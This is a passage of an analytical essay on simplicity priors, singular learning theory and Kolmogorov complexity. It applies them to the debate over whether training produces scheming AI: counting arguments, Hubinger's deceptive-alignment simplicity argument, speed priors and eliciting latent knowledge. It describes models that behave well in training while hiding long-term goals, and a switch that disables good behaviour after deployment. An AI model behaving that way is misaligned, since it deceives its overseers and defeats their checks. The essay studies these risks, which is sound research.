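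The coefficient matters to an idealised Bayesian learner, which begins with a prior distribution over weights and updates it on n examples. The learner's free energy is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to all the data, averaged over the prior. In MDL terms, this is the length of a mixture code. Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions, the free energy is approximately

n × loss + λ log n,

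where the loss is that of the best weights and the remaining terms grow more slowly than log n. For a coin of unknown bias, λ is ½, which gives the ½ log n that MDL charges for one parameter.

One can apply the formula separately to the regions around two solutions, A and B. Suppose that A has a loss 0.01 higher than B, but a learning coefficient 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the extra loss adds 10 to A's free energy relative to B's and the lower coefficient subtracts 69, so the learner strongly favours A. With 100,000 examples, the extra loss adds 1,000 and the lower coefficient subtracts only 115, so the learner favours B. The preference switches at about 9,000 examples. The learning coefficient therefore determines which solution the learner favours when both fit equally well, but if one fits better, the learner will favour that one given enough data.

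### From volume to a two-part code

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned these volumes into a two-part code. Sender and receiver first agree on a finite grid of the distributions that the network can express. The grid is fine enough for one of its points to lie within a distance of about 1/n of any other distribution the network can express. The codeword for a grid point has a length of

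log (total volume of weights / volume of weights close to that point).

This is the surprisal of landing near the point with uniformly random weights, so "simple" again means probable under a measure on weights. The researchers prove that the code exceeds the ideal length by λ log n, plus terms that grow more slowly. The proof requires independent examples and a true distribution that the network can match exactly. Successive words in a text are not independent, and there is no reason to think any language model matches the distribution of text exactly.

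The researchers then tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many stages of training. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of levels and looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by at most 0.5. Models with a higher estimated learning coefficient needed more levels. Over a large part of training, a straight line relating the two accounted for 98% of the variation.

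The fit is better evidence of a close relationship than of the exact formula. In the theory, the number of bits per weight is proportional to λ, but the researchers fitted their line to the number of levels, whose logarithm is the number of bits. Also, the theory describes very small increases in loss, but an increase of 0.5 is large enough to lower the typical probability of the correct next word by about 39%.

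Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large language model. The estimates come from a sampling procedure that is sensitive to its settings, and Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between the estimates and the true values. The rounding experiments do provide some independent evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of the networks. In these models the estimated coefficient rose during training, so the networks became more complex as they learned.

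### Two links to program length

A solution that tolerates imprecise weights need not have a short program, and neither Watanabe's formula nor the two-part code includes a term for program length. Two papers from 2026 formally connect tolerance for imprecise weights to program length.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates K to the size of a network's weights. Many developers use weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. If δ is the smallest non-zero size a weight can have, Musat proves that, as K(f) grows, the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can compute f approaches

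δ² × K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A program can describe a network by listing its non-zero weights. If there are N of them, each needs an address of about log₂ N bits, so the program has about N log₂ N bits. In the other direction, a network can store a program in a large, mostly zero table, where the position of each non-zero entry encodes roughly log₂ N bits. A fixed circuit reads the table and runs the program.

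The theorem applies to looped networks, which repeatedly apply the same layers with a growing memory and can therefore run any program. It also requires weights on a grid of fixed precision. Every non-zero weight then adds at least δ² to the sum, so minimising the sum comes close to minimising the number of non-zero weights. With finer precision, weight decay can make many weights small without setting any to zero.

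The equivalence also holds only in the limit, which may be far from practical sizes. For a program of a million bits, the formula corresponds to about 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ, while the table in Musat's proof would have about 375,000. The two counts come within a factor of two only for programs of more than ten trillion bits, though a more compact table might bring them that close for shorter programs.

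Musat's result concerns the network with the smallest weights, which training may never find. The result also does not carry over to random weights. Musat considers ever larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently at random. Almost none of these networks have a small norm if the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, and almost none ever produce any output if that number stays finite. Musat takes this as partial evidence that common distributions over weights do not reproduce the universal prior, but leaves open what the networks compute in the first case.

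Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the learning coefficient to the universal prior M. They construct a monotone machine that imitates an idealised Bayesian learner. Its random input bits select a smaller and smaller cell in the space of weights, and at each step the machine emits one data item drawn from the model at the centre of the current cell. The cells shrink fast enough to keep the error in the logarithm of the probability at step t below 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, however long the data, so the machine's probability for any data is within a factor of 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's. M includes this machine among its programs, so

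−log M(data) ≤ n × loss + λ log n + smaller terms.

The construction requires a bounded space of weights, a computable model and prior, and probabilities that change smoothly with the weights and never come too close to zero. The formula with λ also requires independent examples and Watanabe's conditions.

The inequality gives only an upper limit on the extra bits M needs, and M can need far fewer. For a coin with a 10% chance of heads, M needs only a constant number of extra bits, while λ log n keeps growing with the number of tosses. The λ log n term is the number of extra bits needed for a typical bias, which no short program specifies. A low learning coefficient therefore guarantees that M will not need many extra bits, but a high one does not show that the shortest program is long.

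### What gradient descent adds

An idealised Bayesian learner chooses weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Developers do not train networks this way, but *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes a version of gradient descent that would work like this. It adds random noise of exactly the right strength to each step. If it runs long enough, its chance of ending in a particular valley of the loss is proportional to the Bayesian evidence for that valley, which is highest for wide, deep valleys. Ordinary training has a different kind of noise and stops much sooner, so researchers have to test experimentally how closely it matches the Bayesian ideal.

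In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made the comparison directly. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starting weights, stopping each copy once it classified every training example correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide.

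The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and versions of SGD, on data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. The Bayesian probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the few most probable functions also made up most of what SGD found. Changing the optimiser or the batch size (the number of examples used in each step) had smaller but measurable effects. This is good evidence that the parameter-function map accounts for most of the bias in small classification tasks. But the researchers treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set, so the comparison cannot show which of two functions SGD is more likely to find if they differ only on other inputs. In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues say that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from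 biases that the optimiser adds.

Gradient descent also affects the order in which a network learns. In the limit of very wide layers, training can behave like regression with a kernel, a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. The network's error splits into components, and a component with eigenvalue κ shrinks as e^(−κt) with training time t. If two components have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, the second is still at about 95% of its original size when the first has fallen to 1%. In common networks, the components with large eigenvalues vary slowly from one input to the next. The network therefore learns broad, low-frequency patterns first, and may never learn the fine detail if training stops early. As Mingard and colleagues note in the 2025 paper, such networks do well when the components with large eigenvalues match the target, but this does not explain why they so often match it in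 real data.

A low-frequency function need not have a short program. A gently varying curve with hundreds of arbitrary coefficients, for example, has a long one. The function sin(1000x) has 1,000 times the frequency of sin(x), but its program is only a few characters longer. Parity has the highest frequency of any function of binary inputs, so a network whose kernel favours low frequencies will learn it last, even though its program fits on one line.

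## Counting arguments for scheming

An AI model may do well in training because it has the goal its developers intended. Or it may have a different goal and behave well only so that it can pursue that goal later, which is called scheming. The two kinds of model would look the same in training. Some researchers take scheming seriously because so many more goals would lead to it, and their argument depends on what "more" means.

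### Carlsmith's two versions

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Developers score a model on episodes, such as conversations or long tasks. To score well without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, closely tied to whatever earns a high score. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, because a high score now may protect that goal from further training and bring power later. A model that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible over the next century and one that wanted to cover the deserts with glass would both give helpful answers today.

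In the strict version of the argument, more schemers than non-schemers get high scores, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that it is "not especially principled".

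Both versions assume a model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own training. *Scheming AIs* considers such a model that is somewhat better than humans and has been trained in the usual ways on varied, lengthy real-world tasks. It gives a probability of about 25% that this model performs well in substantial part to gain power later.

### Four-digit addition

In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. To give correct answers on new inputs, a network has to compute a fairly specific function. A network that has only memorised its training examples can do anything on other inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise than generalise, so training should produce one that memorises.

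Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. Specifying one of them takes about 1.43 billion bits, or 179 megabytes. The network's 992 training examples determine about 14,000 of those bits. A typical function that fits the examples is right on only one in 19,999 of the other pairs. The share of such functions that are right on more than half of those pairs is roughly one in 2^614,000,000, which Belrose and Pope's software rounded to zero, yet networks trained on this task do generalise.

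The parody also fails for networks of different sizes. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, if developers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to the width. By the parody's reasoning, wider networks should generalise worse, because they can express more functions, nearly all of them useless on new inputs.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. They rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples, and the resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored under 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5% on the same test, even though the bad weights were often close to the good ones.

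So even if most functions that fit the training data have some property, it doesn't follow that training is likely to find one with that property. This defeats the strict argument if that argument counts functions. One commenter objected that developers chose gradient descent because it generalises, so generalisation may be an unusual case in which counting arguments fail. Belrose replied that this hardly matters if developers train future systems with gradient descent too. But developers can detect memorising with held-out examples and discard the networks that fail, whereas a competent schemer would pass.

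Belrose and Pope think both arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. They reject the principle altogether. Applied to the orientation of a die at rest, it predicts that dice will often balance on a corner. A die may well first touch the table at a nearly random angle, as another commenter noted, but most angles are unstable. Predicting how it will come to rest requires the physics of rolling as well as a count of angles.

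The philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict the principle of indifference to whatever explains the other variables. That could make the strict argument work if a model had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour, because one could then count goals rather than functions. Belrose and Pope reply that an AI's "goal" is only a description of patterns in its behaviour. Belrose later explained that this reply was a fallback, needed only if some form of indifference reasoning is legitimate. Carlsmith doubts Huemer's rule but thinks explicit goals can explain behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. Even with a goal slot, though, the count depends on how finely goals are distinguished, since "help the user" could be one goal or a million slightly different ones.

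### Counting programs

In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake but denied that he had ever done so. He counts programs instead. The difference matters when, for example, some data points lie on a straight line. Only one function is that line, while a great many others memorise the points. But many programs draw the same line, because one can always add comments and other material that has no effect.

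Another commenter gave this example. Suppose a network amounts to a one-megabyte file, or 8 million bits. It can fit its training data with a lookup table that takes up half the file, or with a rule that takes up one kilobyte. Either way, the rest of the file can contain anything.

| How the file fits the training data | Bits needed | Bits left free | Number of files | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
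| Lookup table | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 2^4,000,000 | up to 2^4,000,000 |
| Short rule | 8,000 | 7,992,000 | 2^7,992,000 | 1 |

Counting functions strongly favors the table, since its free bits can determine what happens on new inputs, but counting files favors the rule by a factor of 2^3,992,000. A random file has a 2^(−8,000) chance of starting with the rule, which is the weight the universal prior gives a program of that length. Counting files therefore predicts that networks will learn to add. Listing the 992 training problems and their answers takes about 40,000 bits, far more than a program for addition.

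A file could also contain the rule and a switch that turns it off outside training. The switch takes up bits, so such files are rarer, but how much rarer depends on how training differs from later use. In the addition task, the training examples were scattered over all the pairs. A switch that turns the rule off for some fixed half of the pairs has a 1 in 2⁹⁹² chance of missing all 992 examples, so a switch that does miss them takes about 992 bits to specify. But if every training example comes from before a certain date, a switch that checks the date could be very short. The commenter also concluded that counting gives little protection when the line between training and use is simple. A schemer waits for a real opportunity to gain power, and that condition is much more like a date than a random scatter of pairs.

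Hubinger then applied the count to scheming. In his model, an aligned system and a schemer have the same knowledge of the world and the same procedure for finding good actions, and differ only in their goals. Specifying the aligned goal takes *a* bits. Specifying that a goal is long-term takes *l* bits, and a further *b* bits determine which long-term goal it is. A schemer can have any long-term goal, so those *b* bits can take any value.

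Suppose that a is 100, l is 80 and b is 50. Each particular long-term goal takes 130 bits, which makes it about a billion times less likely than the aligned goal. But there are 2⁵⁰ of them, so together they are about a million (2²⁰) times more likely than the aligned goal. Scheming can therefore be more likely than alignment even if the aligned goal is simpler than every goal that leads to scheming.

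The parody doesn't refute this version. A network that memorises has to use space to store the training answers. Hubinger's schemer stores none of them, because it uses the same abilities as the aligned system to work out which answers will serve its goal. The count that correctly predicts generalisation can therefore also favour schemers. Hubinger says he would worry much less about deception if networks did tend to memorise.

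All of this requires l to be smaller than a, which is a claim about the simplicity of goals and needs its own evidence. The model also includes only one non-scheming goal. As a commenter objected, many goals might match the training reward closely enough to score well without scheming. In the example, 2²⁰ such goals of 100 bits each would make the two sides equal. Under this measure, the argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

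### Is a fair coin neutral?

Hubinger describes his method as being indifferent between all infinite strings of bits. Belrose called this a misnomer, arguing that no probability distribution can treat all such strings equally and that Hubinger actually uses a weighting that strongly favours short programs. Hubinger replied that he derives this weighting from fair coin flips rather than assuming it. Belrose accepted the derivation but attributed the preference for short programs to a requirement that programs halt.

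Hubinger is right about the mathematics. Fair coin flips give a uniform distribution over infinite strings, although each string has probability zero. A uniform distribution is impossible only over the finite programs, which can be listed one after another. The weighting also does not depend on halting, since programs on Solomonoff's monotone machine may run forever.

Belrose is still right that the result is not neutral. The coin treats the two values of each bit equally, but the reference machine determines what the bits mean. Changing the machine can alter the weight of a single hypothesis by any factor, so it could cancel or reverse the 20-bit advantage in the example. Hubinger acknowledges the problem and suggests choosing a machine whose weighting of hypotheses matches the way neural networks generalise. That would rule out machines that favour memorising, but it would not obviously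 help with scheming, because a schemer and an aligned system give the same answers on every test the developers have run.

Belrose also objected that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are fixed, and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Hubinger agreed that Solomonoff induction is a poor description of neural networks in many ways. He compared his use of it to a proof checker, which can find an invalid step but can't show that the premises are true. Solomonoff induction does show that neural networks' success at generalising is compatible with a counting argument for scheming, which Belrose and Pope had denied.

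### Counting weights

A count that describes real training would have to be over settings of the network's weights. Hubinger says he would count over these settings, but nobody understands them well enough to do it. Belrose says the correct calculation would use the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights. Belrose would not call this a counting argument, because it relies on a known fact about training rather than on the principle of indifference.

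The two sides are closer here than the rest of their exchange suggests. A reader of an early draft recalled that the draft had attributed the parody's failure to confusing functions with weights, and Hubinger said he would have been much happier with that explanation. But Belrose rejects indifference reasoning in general and sees nothing special about functions.

In an earlier talk, Hubinger had said that there is essentially only one model that wants exactly what humans want, but many that reach good behaviour by other routes. Critics pointed out that this cannot be true of weights. Reordering the units of a 40-unit hidden layer does not change the function, so the same network has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ versions. These copies favour neither the aligned model nor the schemer, because a schemer with the same architecture has just as many. Comparing the two would require knowing how much the weights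 can vary without changing each solution, beyond the symmetries they share.

One commenter came close to a real count by assuming a simple design. The model predicts the consequences of each possible action as a list of numbers, and its goal is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training tries a huge number of random sums and keeps one that scores well. That sum may follow the reward almost perfectly, or it may depend mainly on long-term outcomes, so that the model seeks reward in order to keep its goal. The commenter expects the second kind to be more common, because the model has to predict many long-term outcomes to do its job but needs to predict the reward only once.

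A random sum is very unlikely to follow one particular prediction. If there are 100 independent predictions that vary equally, the chance that a random sum has a correlation of at least 0.9 with a given one is about 10⁻³⁷. But gradient descent can find a sum that a random search would practically never reach, because it can adjust the 100 weights directly towards the reward, as ordinary regression does. The design also requires the model to have a separate goal, know what it is and reason explicitly about its training. The commenter thinks these assumptions are open to dispute and the argument itself is unclear.

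Belrose says that whether more weight settings produce schemers is an empirical question, and that the claim that they do could easily be false. He challenged Hubinger to make the argument using the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks. Hubinger welcomed the idea but said that it is hard to get from such low-level properties to something like deception. Mingard and colleagues' experiments with random weights do not help much either, because they cannot separate networks that label the test set identically, as a schemer and a non-schemer would. So when the argument counts weight settings, the question is well defined, but nobody knows the answer.

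### What is left for counting to do

A later exchange under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* began with the claim that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same. "The goal is helpfulness" is only one of many possible sentences, such as "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus". It is also longer than the text "the goal is". These two observations are equivalent if random data fills the memory after the word "is", because the shorter text leaves 12 more characters open. At 8 bits each, that gives it 2⁹⁶ times as many continuations.

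The equivalence holds for any measure in which each additional bit of specification halves the probability, as it does for programs, but it fails for functions, where the lookup table had the most possibilities and the short rule had the most weight. The commenter conceded that counting is evidence against a network being able to deceive or plan ahead, since hardly any random network can do either. The argument applies only to a system already assumed to have those abilities.

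Another participant asked what counting contributes once the possibilities have different weights. Most lottery tickets lose, so a given ticket will probably lose, because every ticket has the same chance. But suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. One can then be about 95% confident that its chance of heads is between 57% and 63%, even though that range covers only 6% of the possibilities.

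The defender answered that one can still count goals if one weights them by their probability. He thought that under any reasonable weighting of the goals that fit the training data, the unwanted ones would vastly outweigh the wanted ones. The critic asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and assistants that follow instructions in languages they were never trained to follow them in. He cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a system learned to play a video game where it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right and ignore the coin. When the coin was placed at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the system learned to go to the coin, even though astronomically many strange rules also fit the new episodes.

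The game shows that a small change in the training data can remove an unwanted goal when the goal leads to visible mistakes. A schemer that understood its situation would make no such mistakes, so the experiment is weaker evidence about scheming than about goals that cause visible mistakes. But the critic's question about counting has no good answer. If "more" means "more probable", the claim that more of the outcomes are schemers only restates the conclusion. It needs support other than a count, such as evidence about simplicity or about how training works.

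### Arguing from ignorance

Carlsmith's hazy version of the counting argument is meant to guide what we believe when we don't know which kinds of model gradient descent favours. In his reply under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he imagines a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. All we know about Bob is that he ate out there on Saturday. Carlsmith thinks we should give a "hefty" probability to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob also had a choice of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Counting would have led us to expect a cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this mistake should change our estimate of where he ate very much. Similarly, he says, before anyone had evidence either way, it was reasonable to worry that networks would memorise their training data, and the fact that they generalise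 instead need not make scheming improbable.

How far Bob's golf should change our minds depends on the alternatives to counting. Suppose we give even odds to two hypotheses, that he chooses each type of venue in proportion to how many there are and that he is equally likely to choose each type. The probability that he chooses a Chinese restaurant is 91% under the first and 33% under the second, for an average of 62%. After he plays golf, the average falls to 46%. Many more such outings could bring it down to 33%, but no further. To get close to zero, we would need evidence that Bob dislikes Chinese food.

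Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of a counting argument alone can't justify a figure this low without positive evidence that training avoids schemers. They offer some, including networks' preference for low-frequency functions. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence of this kind would quickly outweigh his argument, and he thinks it is more useful to study.

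Goals and "ways" of becoming a schemer lack the natural unit of counting that his restaurants have. A May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong makes this objection with Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle about probability. The puzzle involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

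- If one chooses the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the third of the circumference between the opposite corners.
- If one chooses a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to be in the inner half of the radius.
- If one chooses the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint has to fall in a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

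All three methods spread probability evenly, but over different sets of possibilities, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The post argues that counting goals is like making a map projection. It flattens complicated minds onto a simpler space and may distort the proportions, just as the Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

One commenter replied that the choice of space hardly matters here, because friendly goals would be rare in almost any space not designed to favour them. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The reply has some force, since a conclusion that holds under every proposed measure is stronger than one that depends on a single measure. For example, none of Bertrand's three answers makes the longer chord almost certain. But reasonable-looking measures can also differ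 enormously. For four-digit addition, only one in 2^614,000,000 solutions generalises if we count functions, while almost all of them do if we count programs.

The author also gave an example from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce legs, and most of the rest would produce something like a blob of brain tissue. Evolution nevertheless produces intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful. It is unknown whether training selects for friendliness in a comparable way, and counting possible minds cannot answer that question.

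The commenter then asked whether the author would take a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence does not kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. The author conceded that anyone who accepts must have some probability in mind, but would still be reluctant to bet at close to even odds. The author also allowed that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from the way developers train AI systems. The commenter offered invented figures in which a random superintelligent network has one chance in 10^9,999 of being friendly, and training on text and then on feedback raises the chance to around 50%, so that the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on the details of training.

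## Simplicity arguments for deceptive goals

In Hubinger's count of programs, schemers could be more likely than aligned models even though the aligned goal had a shorter description than any single goal that leads to scheming. In an earlier talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), he had made the stronger claim that the simplest schemer's goal has a shorter description than the intended goal. A schemer might want something as simple as gold coins for ever, while an aligned model has to want what its developers want, which could take much longer to describe. Training that favours short descriptions would then favour the schemer.

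### Three model types

Hubinger assumes training so varied and difficult that a model can do well only if it fully understands the world and what its developers want. Three types of model would then do equally well. He explains them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, in which God is looking for people who will follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible strictly to avoid going to hell.

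| Model type | Analogy | Why it behaves well in training | What its goal has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Christ | It wants what the developers want | The whole training objective |
| Corrigibly aligned | Luther | It wants to find out what the developers want and do it | Where to find out what they want |
| Deceptively aligned | Pascal | Good behaviour now serves a different goal later | Any long-term goal |

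As in Hubinger's count of programs, all three types have the same world model and the same procedure for finding good actions, so any difference in length comes from the goal. An internally aligned model has to spell out the training objective in full, while a corrigibly aligned one needs only a pointer to it, though the pointer has to be right in every case. A duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother has a short pointer, which fails if the first thing it sees is a human. The internally and corrigibly aligned goals both get longer as the training objective gets more complex, but the schemer's goal, the simplest long-term one, stays the same length. If the objective is complex enough, the schemer's goal is therefore the shortest of the three.

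If the aligned model is 10 bits behind the deceptive one, it is about 1,000 times less likely, and Hubinger thought a modest change such as combining several models might close the gap. If the gap is 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training completely. He did not know which figure was closer to the real one.

This argument assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger leaned slightly towards that view, but he also considered the possibility that the route matters. For example, copies of the language model BERT sometimes generalised very differently after further training on the same data. In that case, he expects a network to develop rough goals early, such as seeking gold things, and to learn about its own training before those goals are accurate. Perfecting the goals would take many small steps, while extending them into the distant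 future would be a short, simple change. A model that understood its training would then behave perfectly to protect them. This version of the argument compares paths through training rather than lengths of descriptions, so theorems about K neither support nor undermine it.

### What "simple" means for a goal

Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Carlsmith calls this "rewriting simplicity" in *Scheming AIs*. It is the length of the program you would get by translating the network's algorithm into a language such as Python. This measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity, and both depend on the language used.

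Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by how many of the network's parameters, or weights, the algorithm uses, which he calls parameter simplicity. He admits that this idea is less precise, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. It also gives a reason for training to favor simplicity, because a model that uses fewer parameters on its goal has more left for abilities that earn reward.

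He also warns against trivial simplicity, where "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". If half of a town's residents are men and all residents are equally suspect, the hypothesis that the murderer is a man has a surprisal of one bit. The hypothesis that the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog has a higher surprisal. Calling schemers simpler in this sense only means calling them more likely, so it cannot be a reason to think they are more likely.

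The first two measures can give different results for schemers. A schemer has to reason about why a high score is useful and when to stop cooperating. In Hubinger's model, the general procedure for finding good actions does this reasoning, which takes time but no extra code. Carlsmith points out that real networks may be messier and need additional parameters for this reasoning. The schemer could then be the more complex model even if its goal is shorter.

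He also questions how complex the intended goal has to be. Developers may be training a model to collect gold coins within each episode, although discussions of scheming often assume that they are trying to instil something like human values. The description of that gold-coin goal is hardly longer than the description of a goal of getting gold coins for ever.

### Goals the model already understands

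Even if the intended goal involves something as complex as honesty, Carlsmith estimates that a schemer's simpler goal would save at most about a millionth of the network's parameters. The estimate assumes a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1% of them for concepts of this kind and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes an average of at most a million parameters, so a schemer's goal that took only one parameter would save at most about a million.

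But a schemer cannot leave honesty out. It has to understand what its developers want in order to give them what they want, so the concept is in its world model anyway. The relevant quantity is the conditional complexity of the goal, given everything the model already represents. In terms of program length,

K(world model, goal) = K(world model) + K(goal | shortest program for the world model),

up to a constant. The first term is the same for every type of model.

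This weakens Hubinger's comparison even if we accept its premises. An internally aligned model would need a separate description of the training objective only if its goal could not use the one in its world model. A network might store the objective twice, but the shortest program for its behaviour would not. Measured by code length, a built-in goal therefore need not be longer than a pointer to the same goal.

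The schemer's own abilities also limit how long that pointer can be. The schemer can use the shared world model to work out what the developers want, so the model already contains a procedure that finds the answer. An aligned model could run the same procedure and pursue the answer for its own sake. The extra instruction to do so might be about as short as the goal "gold coins for ever". Choosing the right target is difficult, however. Hubinger notes that a pointer could pick out what a certain human says, what the head of the company says or what is stored on a certain computer. A pointer to whatever earns reward might be short too, but it would produce a model that wants reward rather than what its developers intended.

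Carlsmith makes a similar point with "pleasure" and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the harder concept to learn, but for someone who has learned both, it is not obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more machinery than pursuing pleasure. Perhaps a model stores its concepts in a kind of database, with the simplest first. Pleasure might be entry 15, which takes 4 bits to state, and wabi-sabi entry 125,355, which takes 17. A schemer could then use whichever suitable goal has the shortest entry number.

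To gauge that advantage, Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a thousand trillion. Fifty bits can give each concept a separate address. If the shortest non-scheming goal has an address of average length and each bit takes one parameter, scheming saves at most about 50 parameters, or one in every twenty billion in a trillion-parameter model. He regards this as an intuition rather than a worked-out estimate, and concludes that the difference is probably very small.

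### What 50 bits are worth

That conclusion follows if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses. Fifty parameters out of a trillion would hardly affect a model's reward. But Carlsmith also mentions evidence that random weights tend to produce simple functions even before training. In that case, a difference in simplicity that involves only a small share of the network can make a large difference in probability. Under the universal prior, a goal that takes 50 more bits to specify would be 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times less likely.

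The factor could be even larger for the idealised Bayesian learner in singular learning theory. In the regular case, every parameter that needs a precise value adds ½ to the learning coefficient. With a million independent training examples, a solution that needs 50 more such parameters than another would be roughly 2⁴⁹⁸ times less likely, even if both fit equally well. Real training need not behave this way, and a pointer might need almost no extra parameters if it reuses existing weights. Still, to show that a simplicity bias is harmless, one needs to know how much each saved parameter changes a solution's probability, as well as how many are saved.

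A 50-bit difference in Kolmogorov complexity is too small to establish which goal is simpler, because changing the reference machine can shift the complexity by hundreds of bits. A machine with a one-bit instruction for "do what the developers intend" would give the aligned goal the shorter description. Conditioning on the world model does not remove this dependence on the machine, which still determines how to read the pointer. Carlsmith says he is unsure when such constants matter to the argument, but they matter whenever the claimed advantage is smaller than the constant.

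A particular network narrows the choice, since its architecture and existing concepts affect how many weights it takes to turn a concept into a goal. Which goal takes fewer parameters then has an answer, but finding it requires measuring networks, and no general theorem about short programs can replace those measurements.

Taken literally, a strong simplicity bias also implies that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training a model to pursue gold coins would produce one that schemes to maximise hydrogen, even if hydrogen never appeared in its training. Carlsmith doubts this. One could reply that goals prominent in training are simpler for the model to adopt, but the intended goal and the reward are also prominent, so they would get the same advantage.

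### The cost of thinking about deception

Unlike the universal prior, a speed prior penalises a program's running time as well as its length. Schmidhuber introduced the idea. In one simple version, a program of l bits that runs for t steps has weight 2^(−l)/t. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit of length.

Hubinger thinks schemers are clearly at a disadvantage only in speed. An aligned model can act on its goal directly, whereas a schemer first has to work out that it will get more gold later if it does well now, and then what doing well requires.

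Under the simple speed prior, however, this disadvantage is slight. If scheming adds 10% to the running time, the penalty is log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits. A schemer would have to run about a million times as long as the aligned model to lose a 20-bit advantage in length. Hubinger notes that machine learning usually imposes a fixed limit on computation instead, set by the network's size. Such a limit doesn't penalize a schemer unless it needs more computation than the limit allows.

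Developers could penalise computation more heavily, but Hubinger expects this would make models worse. He cites an experiment with translation models of different sizes. Models just large enough to fit the training data perfectly did worst on new text, and larger ones did better again, a pattern called double descent. He concludes that real-world data follow a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior. The experiment is weak evidence for that, since the smaller networks had fewer weights and also used less computation. If fewer weights meant a simpler model, the same curve would count against a simplicity prior.

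Penalizing a model's average running time might help more than penalizing its maximum. One way to do this would be to ask the model to reason in writing and keep the reasoning as short as possible. On easy questions, answering directly would be quicker than reasoning about deception first. Hubinger thinks deception could survive on hard questions, which need long reasoning anyway, so a model might scheme on some inputs and not on others.

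### Honest reporters and human simulators

A similar question about length and speed arises for systems that answer questions about what they know. In 2021 the non-profit Alignment Research Center called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. Developers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases where people can judge the answer.

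An honest reporter translates the system's knowledge into human terms. A human simulator instead predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer whenever the person would be right, but differ if, for example, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera.

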